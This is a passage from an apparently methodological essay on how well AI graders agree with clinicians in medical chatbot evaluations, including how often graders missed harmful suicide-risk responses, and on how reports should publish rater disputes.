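A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The clinicians' 0.426 corresponds to a correlation of 0.27 between two individual clinicians (0.426 ÷ (2 − 0.426)). If two clinicians scored each answer, a third clinician's scores would have a correlation of about 0.34 with their average (0.27 ÷ √(1.27 ÷ 2)). On the table's scale, that is about 0.5, slightly above the jury's 0.474. The average score of two further clinicians would reach about 0.6 on the same scale.

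Borgohain and Mariathas also doubt that the jury has better judgement. They attribute its higher figure to greater consistency, meaning smaller differences in leniency. But Bedi and colleagues had already removed those differences by putting every rater's scores on a common scale, so averaging is a better explanation. The common scale also means that a jury that scored every answer a point too high would have got the same result.

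It is fairer to compare the AI grader and a single expert with the same reference. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) did this for clinical summaries, using as the reference the majority vote of seven physicians on whether a summary contained particular facts. A jury of ten AI models had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The intervals overlap, but in a formal test the jury was not worse than a single physician by more than a set margin. This supports only a narrow claim, because checking whether a fact is present is much easier than judging whether a summary is safe.

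### How often the grader misses harm

A grader can agree well with experts overall and still miss many of the answers that matter most. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI grader for VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human help.

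Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 between clinicians and 0.81 between the main grader, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' consensus. This comparison favours the grader, because a consensus is steadier than one clinician's ratings. But when Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, so the grader agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

Counts of missed harm are more useful than alpha for a decision about safety. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" on 106 of the 450 ratings. The four AI models that Bentley and colleagues tried as graders caught between 82 and 90 of these, so they missed 15% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but caught the fewest harms (82), while GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught the most (90). These differences are small enough to be chance, but choosing a grader by alpha alone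 would have meant choosing the one that missed the most harms.

The choice of denominator can make the same misses look rare or common. In 61 of 1,350 comparisons, or 4.5%, a clinician saw high potential for harm and GPT-4o gave a milder rating. But clinicians saw high potential for harm in only 322 of the comparisons, and GPT-4o gave a milder rating in 19% of those. A reader concerned about missed harm needs the second percentage.

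The clinicians also disagreed sharply among themselves. In 63 of their 229 pairwise disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". To call the grader as good as a clinician at catching harm, researchers would need to know how often one clinician misses harm that two others see. Bentley and colleagues published the ratings, so anyone can calculate that rate.

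All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and received training beforehand and feedback between batches. Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared employer may have inflated the agreement. A fair claim would be that the grader agreed with these trained clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and that it missed some of the harm they saw. A new grader model or rubric version needs its own check.

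### Objections to publishing disputes

The report can begin with the verdict, describe only the disputes that could change a decision, and leave the rest in the data file. Describing every dispute could bury the result. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, a study of 200 items would have about 45 disputes, and HealthBench itself has more than 6,600, which is more than anyone would read.

Before scoring begins, researchers need to set a rule for which disputes the report will describe. Otherwise, they could pick the ones that suit them. For a safety evaluation, a reasonable rule is to describe every dispute in which at least one rater gave the lowest score or named a serious hazard. If that leaves too many to describe individually, they can group those that involve the same hazard.

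A more serious worry is that a developer could use the disagreement to dismiss a warning as mere opinion. If a report states only that two of five experts thought an answer was unsafe, the developer can reply that most of them didn't. Publishing only the average would hide the warning altogether, because the ibuprofen answer passes with a 3.2.

A warning is harder to dismiss if the report names the hazard, cites a source, and states how the other raters responded when they learned of it. To reject the ibuprofen warning, a developer would have to argue that the drug combination is safe, or explain why three doctors were wrong to lower their scores. The same information protects developers from false alarms, since the report would show when the other raters considered a warning and rejected it, and why.

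If the raters hold different professional standards, a developer can fairly point out that competent experts disagree, and the report should state what each side requires and which standard the evaluation applied. If nobody has established why the raters disagree, the disagreement is not evidence that a rater's warning is wrong. When a possible hazard could seriously injure someone, it is sensible to treat the answer as unsafe until an expert in that hazard has checked it.
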